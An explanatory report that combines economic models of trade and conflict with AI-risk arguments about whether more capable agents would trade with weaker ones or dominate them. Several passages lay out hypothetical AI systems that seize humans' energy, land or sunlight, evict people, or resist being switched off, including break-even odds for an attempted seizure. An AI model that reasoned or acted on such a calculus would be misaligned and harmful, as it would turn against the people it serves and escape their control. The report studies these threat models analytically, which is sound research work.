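# Does Greater Capability Reduce or Increase the Value of Controlling Others?

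## What is the question, and why could the answer go either way?

In economics and in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions to reach them, such as a person, a firm, a state, an animal or a computer program. When one agent is much more capable than another, it can bargain with the weaker one or use force. Even in simple cases, it is unclear how that choice changes as the stronger agent grows stronger still. A state that builds better weapons can subdue a neighbour with fewer soldiers. But if it has also built better factories, each soldier it sends abroad could have produced more at home, and the neighbour may have little that the state cannot make for itself.

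### Capability and control

Capability is how well an agent can bring about the outcomes it wants. It has two parts, which need not grow together. Productive capability is how much value the agent gets from each unit of effort or resources it uses without force. A tractor increases it. Coercive capability is how much control over others the agent gets from each unit of effort or resources it spends on force, threats or surveillance. Rifles and camera networks increase it. Many inventions increase both. A railway, for example, can carry grain or troops.

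Control is the ability to determine what another agent does, or what happens to its resources, whether or not that agent agrees. One form is coercion, which means making another agent act by using force or threatening to make it worse off. Another is dispossession, which means taking the other agent's resources without needing its further cooperation. A landowner who makes villagers dig by threatening to beat them has to feed them, watch them and keep them close by, because he wants their digging. If he instead drives them off to make room for sheep, he needs nothing more from them once they have gone.

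An agent's outside option is the best it can get by leaving or refusing a relationship. Villagers who could farm empty land over the hill have a good outside option, and nobody willingly accepts a wage worth less than leaving. Coercing them also takes more effort, because the landowner's threats have little effect unless he fences the valley or patrols the road to stop them leaving. The landowner has an outside option too, and it improves if he learns to dig with machines.

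### Control as a means and control for its own sake

Some agents like control in itself. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall traces part of the human desire for control to the pecking order. When food ran short, a fixed ranking settled who ate and so prevented a fight that would have harmed everyone. The ranking held because people had strong feelings about status and personal dominance. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) likewise attributes much human wealth-gathering to social concerns such as status and influence. An agent that likes control in itself may well dominate others more as it gets richer, much as people with more money buy more of the things they enjoy.

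The harder question concerns agents for whom control has only instrumental value. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sakes, from instrumental goals, which help it reach them. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would control people only to the extent that doing so produced more decimals than putting the same effort elsewhere.

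Evidence from humans is rarely this clear. A king who held on to a province that lost him money may have miscalculated, or he may have liked being obeyed, and his financial records would look the same either way.

### Four options

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists the ways a system that wants resources might get them from others: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". For the purpose of comparing costs, a strong agent can trade with a weak one, coerce it, dispossess it, or leave it alone.

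Trade gets a stronger agent what the weak agent is willing to sell, at a price that at least matches what the weak agent could get without the trade. A coercer avoids that price but must pay for guards and punishments for as long as the arrangement lasts. Dispossession may take many resources up front and few afterwards, but an agent that destroys or expels its neighbour can no longer buy anything from it. Manipulation is hard to classify because the victim agrees, but on false grounds. The resources it requires seem most like those needed for coercion, since the manipulator still needs the victim to act.

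An agent neither gains nor loses anything by leaving another agent alone, so doing so is its best option only when every other option would leave it worse off. The physicist Frank Tipler has asserted that powerful machines would simply ignore humanity because resources are so abundant (cited in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with no concern for the places where people live would still have reason to reshape them. Even if resources are abundant elsewhere, an indifferent agent can also take the nearest ones if they are easy to take.

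### Three channels

Greater capability changes the ranking of these options in three ways.

One reason greater capability could increase the value of controlling others is that better weapons and surveillance let an agent obtain the same control with less effort. Bostrom makes a similar point about resources in space. Once someone can build a self-copying probe, a single successful launch could in time open up a large part of the universe, so expansion is worthwhile even if each extra bit of matter is worth very little. This argument assumes that nobody lives there. It applies to inhabited places only if capability also makes resistance easier to overcome, which is a separate matter from making those places easier to reach.

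Greater capability also makes the effort that goes into force more valuable in other uses. The opportunity cost of control is what that effort would have yielded in its best alternative use. Omohundro expects a rational system to divide its resources so that the last unit in each use adds equally to its goals. If so, the system will move effort from production into force only while force returns more. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, an essay based on a paper that Hall gave in 2008, gives an example. Hall reckoned that a single human-level AI would add so little to the work of some 30,000 AI researchers that it would do better to work as an accountant and buy hardware with its salary than to work on improving itself. Hall was comparing trade with self-sufficiency, not with force. But an AI that spent the same hours breaking into a data centre would also lose that salary, and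 a better accountant would lose more.

The remaining channel is dependence, the degree to which one agent's success requires something only the other can supply. A more capable agent may need the other less. Economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models such a change in two stages. At first, machines do only the few jobs where their advantage is strongest, and they complement human labour in the remaining jobs, so wages rise as computers improve. Later, machines take over most jobs, substitution can come to outweigh complementarity, and wages can fall. When someone's work loses value, there is less reason to force them to work, but also less reason to pay them or to keep them around at all.

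All this depends on whose capability grows. Absolute capability is what an agent can do with a given amount of effort, and relative capability is how that compares with what others can do. The value of an agent's time in production depends mainly on its absolute capability. The effort needed to overpower others depends on relative capability, because the weaker side resists. If its walls improve as fast as the stronger side's cannon, a siege takes as long as before. So progress that everyone shares increases the production an agent gives up by fighting without making victory any easier, whereas a lead that one agent keeps to itself can increase what it gives up and also make victory easier. Bostrom allows for something like this when he says that agents competing with others of similar powers may not find further acquisition worthwhile.

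### A worked example

The following example is this report's own device, and the numbers are invented. A strong agent can coerce a weak one and get 10 from it. Coercion takes *q* units of effort, each of which would have produced *w* if the strong agent had put it into ordinary work. Alternatively the strong agent can trade, which yields 4 after all costs. Suppose for now that it has no use for the weak agent's land. Coercion then beats trade by

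10 − *wq* − 4.

A rise in productive capability raises *w*, and a rise in coercive capability lowers *q*.

| Value of a unit of effort, *w* | Effort that force takes, *q* | Cost of force, *wq* | Coercion, net | Trade | Coercion minus trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | −6 | 4 | −10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

At the start (*w* = 1, *q* = 8), the strong agent prefers trade to coercion by a small margin of 2. If it becomes twice as productive and no better at force, the margin grows to 10. If it instead becomes four times better at force and no more productive, it prefers coercion by 4. If it becomes four times better at both, it prefers trade by 2 again. The agent prefers coercion whenever the product *wq* is below 6, so it can become enormously more capable and still prefer trade, or switch to coercion after a modest improvement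 in weapons.

The example assumes that the 10 and the 4 stay fixed while *w* rises. Suppose instead that the strong agent's better tools also make the weak agent's labour more valuable, as when a slave can produce more with a machine than with a hoe. If coercion then yields 10*w* and trade 4*w*, coercion's advantage becomes *w*(6 − *q*), and its sign depends only on *q*. With *q* = 2, coercion wins at every level of productivity, and its advantage grows as productivity rises. So the opportunity-cost argument for peaceful dealing needs the gains from controlling others to grow more slowly than the gains from the strong agent's own work, which will happen in some cases but not others.

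Now suppose the strong agent needs the weak one less, because it has built machines that do most of what the weak agent used to do. Coercion then brings in only 2 and trade only 0.5. The strong agent has also found a use for the land, which is worth 6 and takes one unit of effort to clear. If *w* stays at 4 and *q* at 2, coercion nets 2 − 8 = −6, trade nets 0.5, and dispossession nets 6 − 4 = 2, so dispossession is the best option.

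If trade had still been worth 4, the strong agent would have kept trading and not seized the land. Seizure became worthwhile because the owner's services were no longer worth more than the land. High productivity still gives the owner some protection, because trade becomes the better option again if *w* rises above 5.5 while clearing the land takes a full unit of effort. But at *w* = 8, a machine that halves that effort brings the value of dispossession back to 2. In this example greater capability has made coercion pointless and eviction profitable, so a single figure for "the value of control" can mislead.

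### Where the dispute about AI began

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. Nearly every goal needs resources, so sufficiently advanced systems will tend to seek them unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, describes a chess-playing robot that steals resources and resists being switched off, because both help it play more chess and nothing in its goal counts against hurting people. Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. A convergent instrumental goal is one that helps achieve a very wide range of final goals, and Bostrom includes acquiring resources among them. He adds in a footnote that people might be threats to such a machine and are certainly made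 of matter it could use.

Hall and the AI researcher Mark Waser started from the same self-interested agent and expected it to cooperate. Waser argued in 2008 that ethical behaviour is an attractor, a state towards which intelligent systems tend to move. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* gives selfish reasons for this. An ethical agent gets help and avoids interference, so it achieves more of its own goals. Hall relied partly on comparative advantage, the economic principle that parties of unequal skill can both gain by specialising and trading, and concluded that AIs would profit from trade with people however productive they became. He also cited World Bank figures showing that natural resources make up about 26 percent of total wealth in poor countries and 2 percent in rich ones, where most wealth lies in people's skills and in institutions such as the rule of law. Such wealth is hard to seize,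 but this protects its owners only from someone who still wants what their skills produce.

The two camps partly agree. Omohundro's own list of methods begins with trade, and Bostrom grants that circumstances might make cooperation the machine's best policy, but he worries that it would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who put the resource argument into a formal model, find that agents trade only while they gain more by trading than by taking. Some philosophers doubt the starting premise. Tarsney, who defends part of it, reports that J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts some convergent goals but does not count power among them. Hall wrote that his own forecast could fail if abilities differ far more among AIs than among people, a gap that an early lead in acquiring resources might widen. The evolutionary pressure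 towards returning favours could then disappear.

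## Does comparative advantage make trade better than domination?

Hall's case for trade between AIs and people rested partly on comparative advantage, a two-hundred-year-old result about foreign trade. The result is correct, but it only compares trading with not trading, and a strong enough agent could also take what it wants.

### Ricardo's law

The economist David Ricardo gave the classic example in the chapter *On Foreign Trade* of his 1817 book *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. England and Portugal both make cloth and wine, and the table shows how many men must work for a year to make one unit of each.

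| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal needs less labour for both goods, which economists call an absolute advantage, but its lead is much larger in wine. Making a unit of wine uses labour that could have made about 0.89 units of cloth (80/90) in Portugal and 1.2 in England. Wine therefore has a lower opportunity cost in Portugal, and cloth has a lower one in England. Each country has a comparative advantage in the good for which its opportunity cost is lower than the other country's.

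Suppose each country wants one unit of cloth and one of wine. Without trade, England needs 220 men and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, and Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one for one, England needs 200 men and Portugal 160. Any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine leaves both better off than without trade.

The argument assumes that each party keeps its own land, labour and tools, that each may refuse a bad offer, and that deals are easy to make. Ricardo's chapter shows how much the argument depends on resources staying where they are. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be even better off if English capital and labour moved to Portugal and made the cloth there. On his figures, the two countries need 390 men without trade and 360 with it, but would need only 340 if everyone worked in Portugal at Portuguese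 efficiency. He thought this did not happen because owners fear for property they cannot watch over and dislike leaving home.

Ricardo was thinking of owners who move by choice and keep what they own. Conquest can also transfer resources to more productive users, but the previous owners get none of the gain.

The right to refuse matters as much. England will not pay more than 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine because it can make its own wine. If Portugal could burn the English vineyards, England might have to pay 2 units. The two countries would specialise just as before, but England would be worse off than if it had never met Portugal. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job but not who gets the output, so a ruler who conquered both countries would also have the English make cloth and the Portuguese make wine.

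### The hamburger and the cat video

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a numerical example of trade between a human and an AI. The human can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules of energy. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the human makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. The human uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make two hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 needed to make a video.

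But the human used 10,000 joules to make that one video, and the AI could have made 500 with the same energy. Trade saves the AI 10 joules, while taking the human's energy gets it 10,000.

The next table extends the example to AIs that are more and less efficient than Armstrong's. The exchange rate stays at two hamburgers for a video. If the AI tries to seize the energy, the trade ends whether the attempt succeeds or fails, but for now we assume the AI loses nothing else.

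| AI's cost of a hamburger / a video (joules) | Saved by one trade (joules) | Videos the AI could make with the human's 10,000 joules | Chance of success at which seizure breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 / 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | certainty |
| 50 / 200 | 100 | 50 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 / 20 (Armstrong's case) | 10 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 / 2 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the top row, the AI is worse than the human at making videos, and it has no reason to prefer theft. Each improvement after that makes theft more attractive relative to trade.

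Armstrong gives much longer odds than the table does. If the human can make a hundred videos a day and the world lasts one day, he has the AI attempt a seizure with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. At those odds the AI gains one video on average, since it could make 50,000 with the human's million joules. But this leaves out the hundred trades the AI gives up by trying, which are worth 1,000 joules, so the break-even chance is 1 in 1,000. He also argues that a longer future would make the AI accept even worse odds. That is true if the attempt involves a one-off loss, which a longer future spreads over more days, but the break-even chance never falls below 1 in 1,000, because trade and seizure both bring daily gains. His conclusion still holds, since few people would want to rely on a neighbour who would attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

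The column of videos can mislead, because energy that the AI uses for an attack could also have made videos. Measured in joules, the prize is 10,000 in every row, but the saving from trade shrinks to almost nothing as the AI becomes more efficient. An attack that is sure to work and uses 5,000 joules in every row would gain the AI a net 5,000. That is less than the 10,000 that trade saves in the top row, but more than trade saves in any other row.

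Armstrong grants that an AI will trade if people already have some other protection against seizure. He also explains that countries often trade with weaker neighbours because one country is very rarely far ahead at everything, and because much of what an invader would want lies in infrastructure and people, which take time to rebuild or win over.

### Sunlight and horses

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against a hope like Tipler's, that the solar system is too large for powerful machines to bother with Earth. If such a machine surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap to keep Earth lit. That is the same proportion as $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give someone $77, but that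 gives him no reason to do so, and the same applies to the machine.

Earth might instead buy its sunlight, but it would have to sell the machine something worth more than whatever the machine could make with the same light, and no other supplier could offer it for less. Yudkowsky likens this to raising the $77 by selling Arnault a cookie. Ricardo's law does not guarantee that Earth has such a product, and as in Armstrong's example, the better the machine is at using energy, the less likely Earth is to have one. The law also assumes that both parties continue to exist. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans could gain more from Native Americans' land than from trading with its owners, and that after cars arrived, a horse's work was not always worth the cost of its hay.

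Commenters on the essay objected that Arnault has given away about $100 million, so a rich agent with even a mild liking for humanity might leave the gap. That is fair, but an agent that values others only as means would need a reason other than kindness. It might decide that evicting people is more trouble than it's worth, since the gain is only 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. But it would have to evict them only once, and it would collect the extra sunlight for as long as the Sun shone.

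A reply to Yudkowsky later that month argued that horses are the wrong example because Ricardo's law covers parties that can refuse to trade, and horses never could. Their owners decided whether they worked and whether they lived. The reply also extended the sunlight argument by saying that even if people could make more from the light than the machine could, a machine able to take the light might put them to work by force. So high productivity does not protect people from an agent that can take their output by force without damaging it.

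### Why people do not trade with ants

Many kinds of output cannot be obtained by force. Sceptics of trade between AIs and humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) agrees, but disputes the usual explanation that ants have nothing worth buying and that people could take it if they did. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops and carry glue into small cracks. People could kill the ants and keep some dirt, but they could get almost none of these services by force.

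Grace then estimates what it would cost to hire an ant colony to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 to tempt the colony away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs she guesses fall on the floor. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. The numbers are rough, but there seems to be room for a deal. She argues that it doesn't happen because nobody can tell the ants what the job is or that they would be paid for it. Even a very simple message would help, such as an offer of honey in the garden if they all left the house. AIs and people can talk to each other, so they would not face this barrier.

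Commenters disagreed about whether communication is enough for trade. Robin thought it was, because monkeys trade with people in experiments and in Bali. The Bali monkeys steal tourists' belongings and return them for snacks, and they can bargain because they hold something the tourist wants and cannot easily grab. Lorenzo Buonanno replied that people do not trade with bees or farmed animals, and that slave owners did not trade with slaves. Yet slaves understood what their owners wanted. Dogs understand rewards too, and people still own them and breed them to be more useful.

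The two sides describe different kinds of service. Force can work when a guard can see whether a slave is digging, or when the work doesn't depend on consent, as with bees making honey. It works badly when the worker must go where the master can't follow, or can do harm by working carelessly. For example, the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, eats parasites off larger fish, sometimes from inside their mouths. AdamSmithWorks' *Smithian Exchange Among Non-Human Animals* describes how predators that could easily swallow it usually let it finish.

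Rob Bensinger's reply is harder to answer. He wrote that flesh-and-blood humans are the best equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only for their usefulness would eventually phase them out. Grace concedes much of this. Ants can do things that people cannot, but AIs may eventually do everything that people can, which would make people less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people. She still thinks that an unskilled creature has something to offer, if only to move out of the way when asked. Moving would spare it from being killed as an obstacle, but it would lose its home.

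### When the gain is too small to live on

Every deal has transaction costs, which are the resources spent finding a partner, explaining the job, checking the work and enforcing the bargain. Armstrong's AI saves 10 joules on each video by trading, so it stops trading if dealing with the human uses 11. If it becomes ten times as efficient, trading saves it only 1 joule, so much smaller transaction costs would end the trade. Some of these costs would fall as the AI improved, but it might still have to wait for a slow partner and correct their mistakes. Similarly, few offices would take on a seven-year-old who offered to work for free, because supervising the child would cost more than the work was worth.

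Even when a trade is worth making despite these costs, it may give the weaker party too little to live on. The stronger party won't give more for something than it would spend making it, so the more efficient it is, the less it will offer. Armstrong's AI would give at most 20 joules of its own effort for a video. A person who sold it a hundred videos a day would earn at most 2,000 joules, while a human body uses about 8.6 million joules a day, based on Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts.

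Armstrong's AI could feed that person on its 5-joule hamburgers, but a real hamburger contains about two million joules of food energy, and no machine can make one out of less. Videos have no comparable minimum, so machines can keep getting cheaper at the work people sell long after food has stopped getting cheaper, until a day's work no longer buys a day's food. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out more generally that comparative advantage implies nothing about how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. People who own a farm can turn down a starvation wage and live off the land, but people who have to buy their food can't, including farmers who have lost their land.

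### Wages when machines can do everything

Some economists think human wages could stay high even so. Noah Smith makes the case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, posted on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026. Suppose a certain amount of computing power (compute) can run either an AI doctor that produces $1,000 of value an hour or an AI engineer that produces $2,000. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI doctor produces five times as much as the human, but running it would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medical care, so the human sees the patient.

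The argument works because compute is scarce and people do not need it to live. Smith says it can fail for things both sides need. If the owners of AI can turn more energy and land into more AI, they may bid up the price of both until people cannot afford food. In his clarifications, he therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

It is uncertain how long compute will stay scarce. An Econlib essay from May 2026 argues that it will remain so, partly because transistors are nearing the size of atoms. The essay estimates that further shrinking could increase density about 140-fold, less than the 280-fold fall in the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level system between 2022 and 2024. This comparison is weak because the 140 is a ratio of lengths, whereas the number of transistors on a chip depends on area, and because a 280-fold fall in two years cannot have come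 mainly from smaller transistors. The essay's better argument is that people find new uses for compute as it gets cheaper, which sustains demand.

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models what happens in the long run, when compute can do every kind of valuable work and its supply keeps growing. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy production, and supplementary if the economy can, as perhaps with live entertainment. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers are alike, output approaches

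*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *CH*).

Here *Q* is the total supply of compute, *H* is the number of workers, *C* is the compute needed to replace one worker and *A* is the output from each unit of compute. An extra worker adds *AC* to output, so the wage is *AC*, the value of the compute each worker saves. *Q* keeps growing while *CH* does not, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If ten billion people each supplied 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range for the human brain, they would supply 10<sup>28</sup> in total. Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10<sup>54</sup> for all compute.

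This contradicts part of Smith's case. Smith expects the opportunity cost of AI to rise without limit as society gets richer, which would raise human pay. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of compute settles at *A* and wages stop growing. In a second version, AI also does research. Better technology then multiplies the output of both people and machines, so the model's equations imply that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output.

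Restrepo explains why AIs and people do not specialise in different work, although readers of Ricardo might expect them to. If only people did some of the bottleneck tasks, the supply of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the economy back. So AI moves into those tasks too. Ricardo's model gives a similar result when one country is very large, because that country makes both goods and its own costs set the price. If Portugal were so big that it still had to make some cloth at home, a unit of English cloth would sell for 1.125 units of wine. Portugal would need 90 men to make that much wine, the same number it would need to make the cloth itself.

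At that price England gets the whole gain from trade and Portugal gets none. The wage *AC* likewise gives the worker the whole gain, because it is the most that anyone would pay for the work. That is good for the worker's income, but it means the buyer loses nothing if the trade ends. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in the world of the model they would not be missed. Supplementary work is a partial exception, because where people still do it, they cost less than the machines that could replace them, so the buyer saves something.

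Restrepo also shows that total wages end up no lower than before the machines arrived. If they were lower, a group of workers could form a separate economy without AI and produce more than they were being paid. This assumes that the workers are free to leave and have somewhere to go. Restrepo notes that the proof fails if production also needs something like land or energy, which the separate economy would have to compete for. Even then, Restrepo argues, people's total income from wages and land would rise, because people own the land. Like Ricardo's argument, this one depends on secure property and a right to refuse.

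### When the trade argument holds

Let *G* be what the stronger party saves by buying from the weaker one instead of making the thing itself, and let *t* be its cost of dealing. Let *R* be what the weaker party's resources would yield in the stronger party's hands, and *F* the cost of taking them. The stronger party prefers trade to dispossession when

*G* − *t* > *R* − *F*.

With Armstrong's figures, *G* is 10 joules and *R* is 10,000. Even if dealing takes no energy, *F* has to exceed 9,990 joules for trade to be the better choice. Nearly all of the human's protection comes from the energy that seizure takes, and the gains from trade add only 10 joules. Gains from trade protect a weaker party much more when it has little to seize and provides a service that the stronger party cannot easily replace. A cleaner wrasse provides little food but cleans well, so the predator does better by letting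 it work even when *F* is close to zero.

Trade must also be worth more to the stronger party than forced labour. It will be if people work less well under threat, or if guarding them costs more than the wages saved. To live by trade, the weaker party must also earn enough to cover its food and shelter. It is most likely to earn that much while the stronger party is short of something people do not need themselves, such as compute, or while people own enough land and energy to refuse lower pay.

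## When does a stronger party fight instead of produce?

Whether a stronger party gains more from trade or from dispossession depends partly on how the weaker party responds. The weaker party can make its resources harder to take by resisting, and each farmer it arms leaves less of a harvest to steal. The stronger party also has to choose between weapons and crops. Economists have built models in which both sides make this choice at once. Trygve Haavelmo published the first in 1954, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas recount in *Economics of Conflict* (2006). It had little influence, and most of the work began in the late 1980s with Jack Hirshleifer.

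### Hirshleifer's four equations

The best-known version comes from Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*. Two parties, 1 and 2, start with resources *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>. In the notation of Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a worked implementation of the model, the four equations are:

1. Resource split: *R*<sub>1</sub> = *E*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> = *E*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub>
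2. Joint production: *I* = *A*(*E*<sub>1</sub><sup>1/*s*</sup> + *E*<sub>2</sub><sup>1/*s*</sup>)<sup>*s*</sup>
3. Contest success function: *p*<sub>1</sub> = *F*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*F*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *F*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>) and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>
4. Division of income: *I*<sub>1</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*I* and *I*<sub>2</sub> = *p*<sub>2</sub>*I*

Here *E* is the effort a party puts into production and *F* is the effort it puts into fighting. The two parties together produce a total income *I*, which rises with the general level of productivity, *A*. The number *s* measures how much each party's work adds to the value of the other's. When *s* = 1, total income is the sum of their outputs.

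A contest success function turns each party's fighting effort into *p*, which is either its share of the total income or its chance of winning all of it. These are equivalent for a party that cares only about its average income. The number *m* is the decisiveness of conflict. A side that puts in twice as much fighting effort as the other gets 67% of the income at *m* = 1, 80% at *m* = 2 and 97% at *m* = 5. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War made conflict more decisive than it had been with medieval feudal levies.

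The fourth equation puts everything both parties make into a common pool. Neither has a secure claim even to its own harvest, so *F* covers defence as well as attack.

### How the richer side loses its advantage

Suppose party 1 has 200 units of resources, party 2 has 100, and *A*, *s* and *m* are all 1. Party 1's income is then

*F*<sub>1</sub> / (*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub>) × (300 − *F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>).

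When a party puts one more unit into fighting, its share rises but the pool shrinks by one unit. Party 1 does best where these effects balance, which is at *F*<sub>1</sub> = *p*<sub>2</sub>*I*, and party 2 does best at *F*<sub>2</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*I*. Both conditions hold only if *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> equal the same amount, *F*. Each share is then a half, so *F* = *I*/2. Since *I* = 300 − 2*F*, each side puts 75 into fighting.

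That leaves 125 units of production from the richer party and 25 from the poorer one. They split the total of 150 equally, getting 75 each. With secure property they would have had 200 and 100, so the richer party loses 125 to the conflict and the poorer one only 25. The richer party can't gain by arming more. If it raised its fighting effort to 85, its share would rise to 53%, but total production would fall to 140 and its income would fall slightly, to 74.4.

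Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have more reason to fight. In the example, the poorer side puts three quarters of its resources into fighting and the richer side three eighths, which is 75 units each. Beyond that point, either side would lose more than it gained by putting another unit into fighting. The richer side therefore puts its extra 100 units into production and loses half of the resulting output.

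Hirshleifer distinguished a strong form of the paradox, in which incomes end up equal, from a weak form, in which the gap only narrows. At *m* = 1, the strong form holds until one side has three times the other's resources. If the two sides have resources of 400 and 100, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and the richer side puts in about 124. The richer side then ends up with an income of 153 and the poorer side with 124, so having four times the resources gives it only about a quarter more income.

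General progress does not change how much the parties fight. If *A* doubles, both incomes double, but each side still puts 75 into fighting because the prize has grown as fast as the production given up by fighting, as in the earlier example of the slave with a machine.

Greater mutual need, meaning a higher *s*, doesn't bring peace here either, since two equally rich parties put the same share of their resources into fighting at every value of *s*. Between unequal parties, a higher *s* restores part of the richer side's lead, because the poorer side can spare less for war when its scarce labour becomes more valuable in production. With *s* = 2 and the original resources, the richer side gets 168 and the poorer side 127.

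The common pool matters more. If half of each side's output were safe from the other, each would put only 37.5 into fighting, and they would end with 137.5 and 87.5. The paradox is therefore strongest where nobody's property is safe. Ricardo's trading countries are at the opposite extreme, because they keep whatever they don't choose to sell.

### When conflict is more decisive

The equal split also depends on the poorer side being able to match the richer side's fighting effort. As conflict becomes more decisive, both sides want to fight more, and the poorer side runs out of resources first. The table keeps the richer side's resources at 200 and the poorer side's at 100.

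| Decisiveness, *m* | Fighting effort, richer / poorer | Total income | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 / 75 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 / 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 111 / 100 | 89 | 51 | 37 |
| 4 | 117 / 100 | 83 | 54 | 29 |
| 5 | 119 / 100 | 81 | 57 | 24 |

At *m* = 2, the poorer side is already putting all its resources into fighting. At *m* = 3, the richer side puts more into fighting than the poorer side and gets more income, but less than twice as much, even though it started with twice the resources. The conflict increases the richer side's relative advantage only when *m* is above about 4.3.

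Even then, the richer side has only 57 at *m* = 5, less than it had at *m* = 1 and far less than the 200 it could make if nobody fought. It has gained on its rival mainly because the rival has lost so much.

Whether the paradox applies to a given conflict therefore depends heavily on *m*, but when Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, they knew of no empirical estimates of *m* or of any contest success function. Without a value for *m*, a richer side's victory or defeat in a real war is weak evidence for or against the model.

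### The laboratory test

Researchers can set *m* in a laboratory. For *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 people. Pairs of players divided their resources between production and fighting, and the formula then split their joint output. According to Abbink's *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, the game had 12 versions. Players' resources ranged from equal to very unequal, *m* was 1 or 4, and players either kept the same partner or met different ones.

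The results broadly matched the model. People fought more when conflict was more decisive. The poorer players gained on the richer ones in the versions where the model predicted they would, and not in the others. Players' choices were much closer to the selfish prediction than to the cooperative one, in which they would have fought as little as possible.

Players did fight somewhat less than predicted, though. Durham and colleagues found that this tendency to cooperate was stronger with fixed partners, and stronger in the sixteenth round than over the whole game, which suggests that some pairs learned to trust each other. The poorer players also usually kept something back when the model predicted they would put everything into fighting. Abbink points out that a player who should spend everything can only err by spending too little, so this may be ordinary error rather than reluctance to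 fight.

That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why fighting was lower in general. In simpler contests for a fixed prize, experimenters regularly find that players spend more than they should. So whether people fight more or less than the model predicts seems to depend on the game, but its main prediction about rich and poor still holds.

### When the stronger side is better at producing

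The experiment made some players richer, but a more capable agent may instead get more out of the same resources. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each party uses resources to make weapons, called guns, and goods, called butter. A unit of resources makes one gun for either party, but it makes *β*<sub>1</sub> units of butter for party 1 and *β*<sub>2</sub> for party 2.

Suppose party 1 makes 4 units of butter from each unit of resources and party 2 makes 1. Each gun then costs party 1 four units of butter and party 2 only one. As long as both make some butter, their choices satisfy

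*G*<sub>2</sub> / *G*<sub>1</sub> = (*β*<sub>1</sub> / *β*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/(*m*+1)</sup>,

where *G* is the number of guns. At *m* = 1 the less productive party makes twice as many guns. If each starts with 100 units of resources, party 1 makes about 42 guns and party 2 makes about 83. Total output is 250 units of butter. Party 1, which made nearly all of it, gets 83, and party 2 gets 167.

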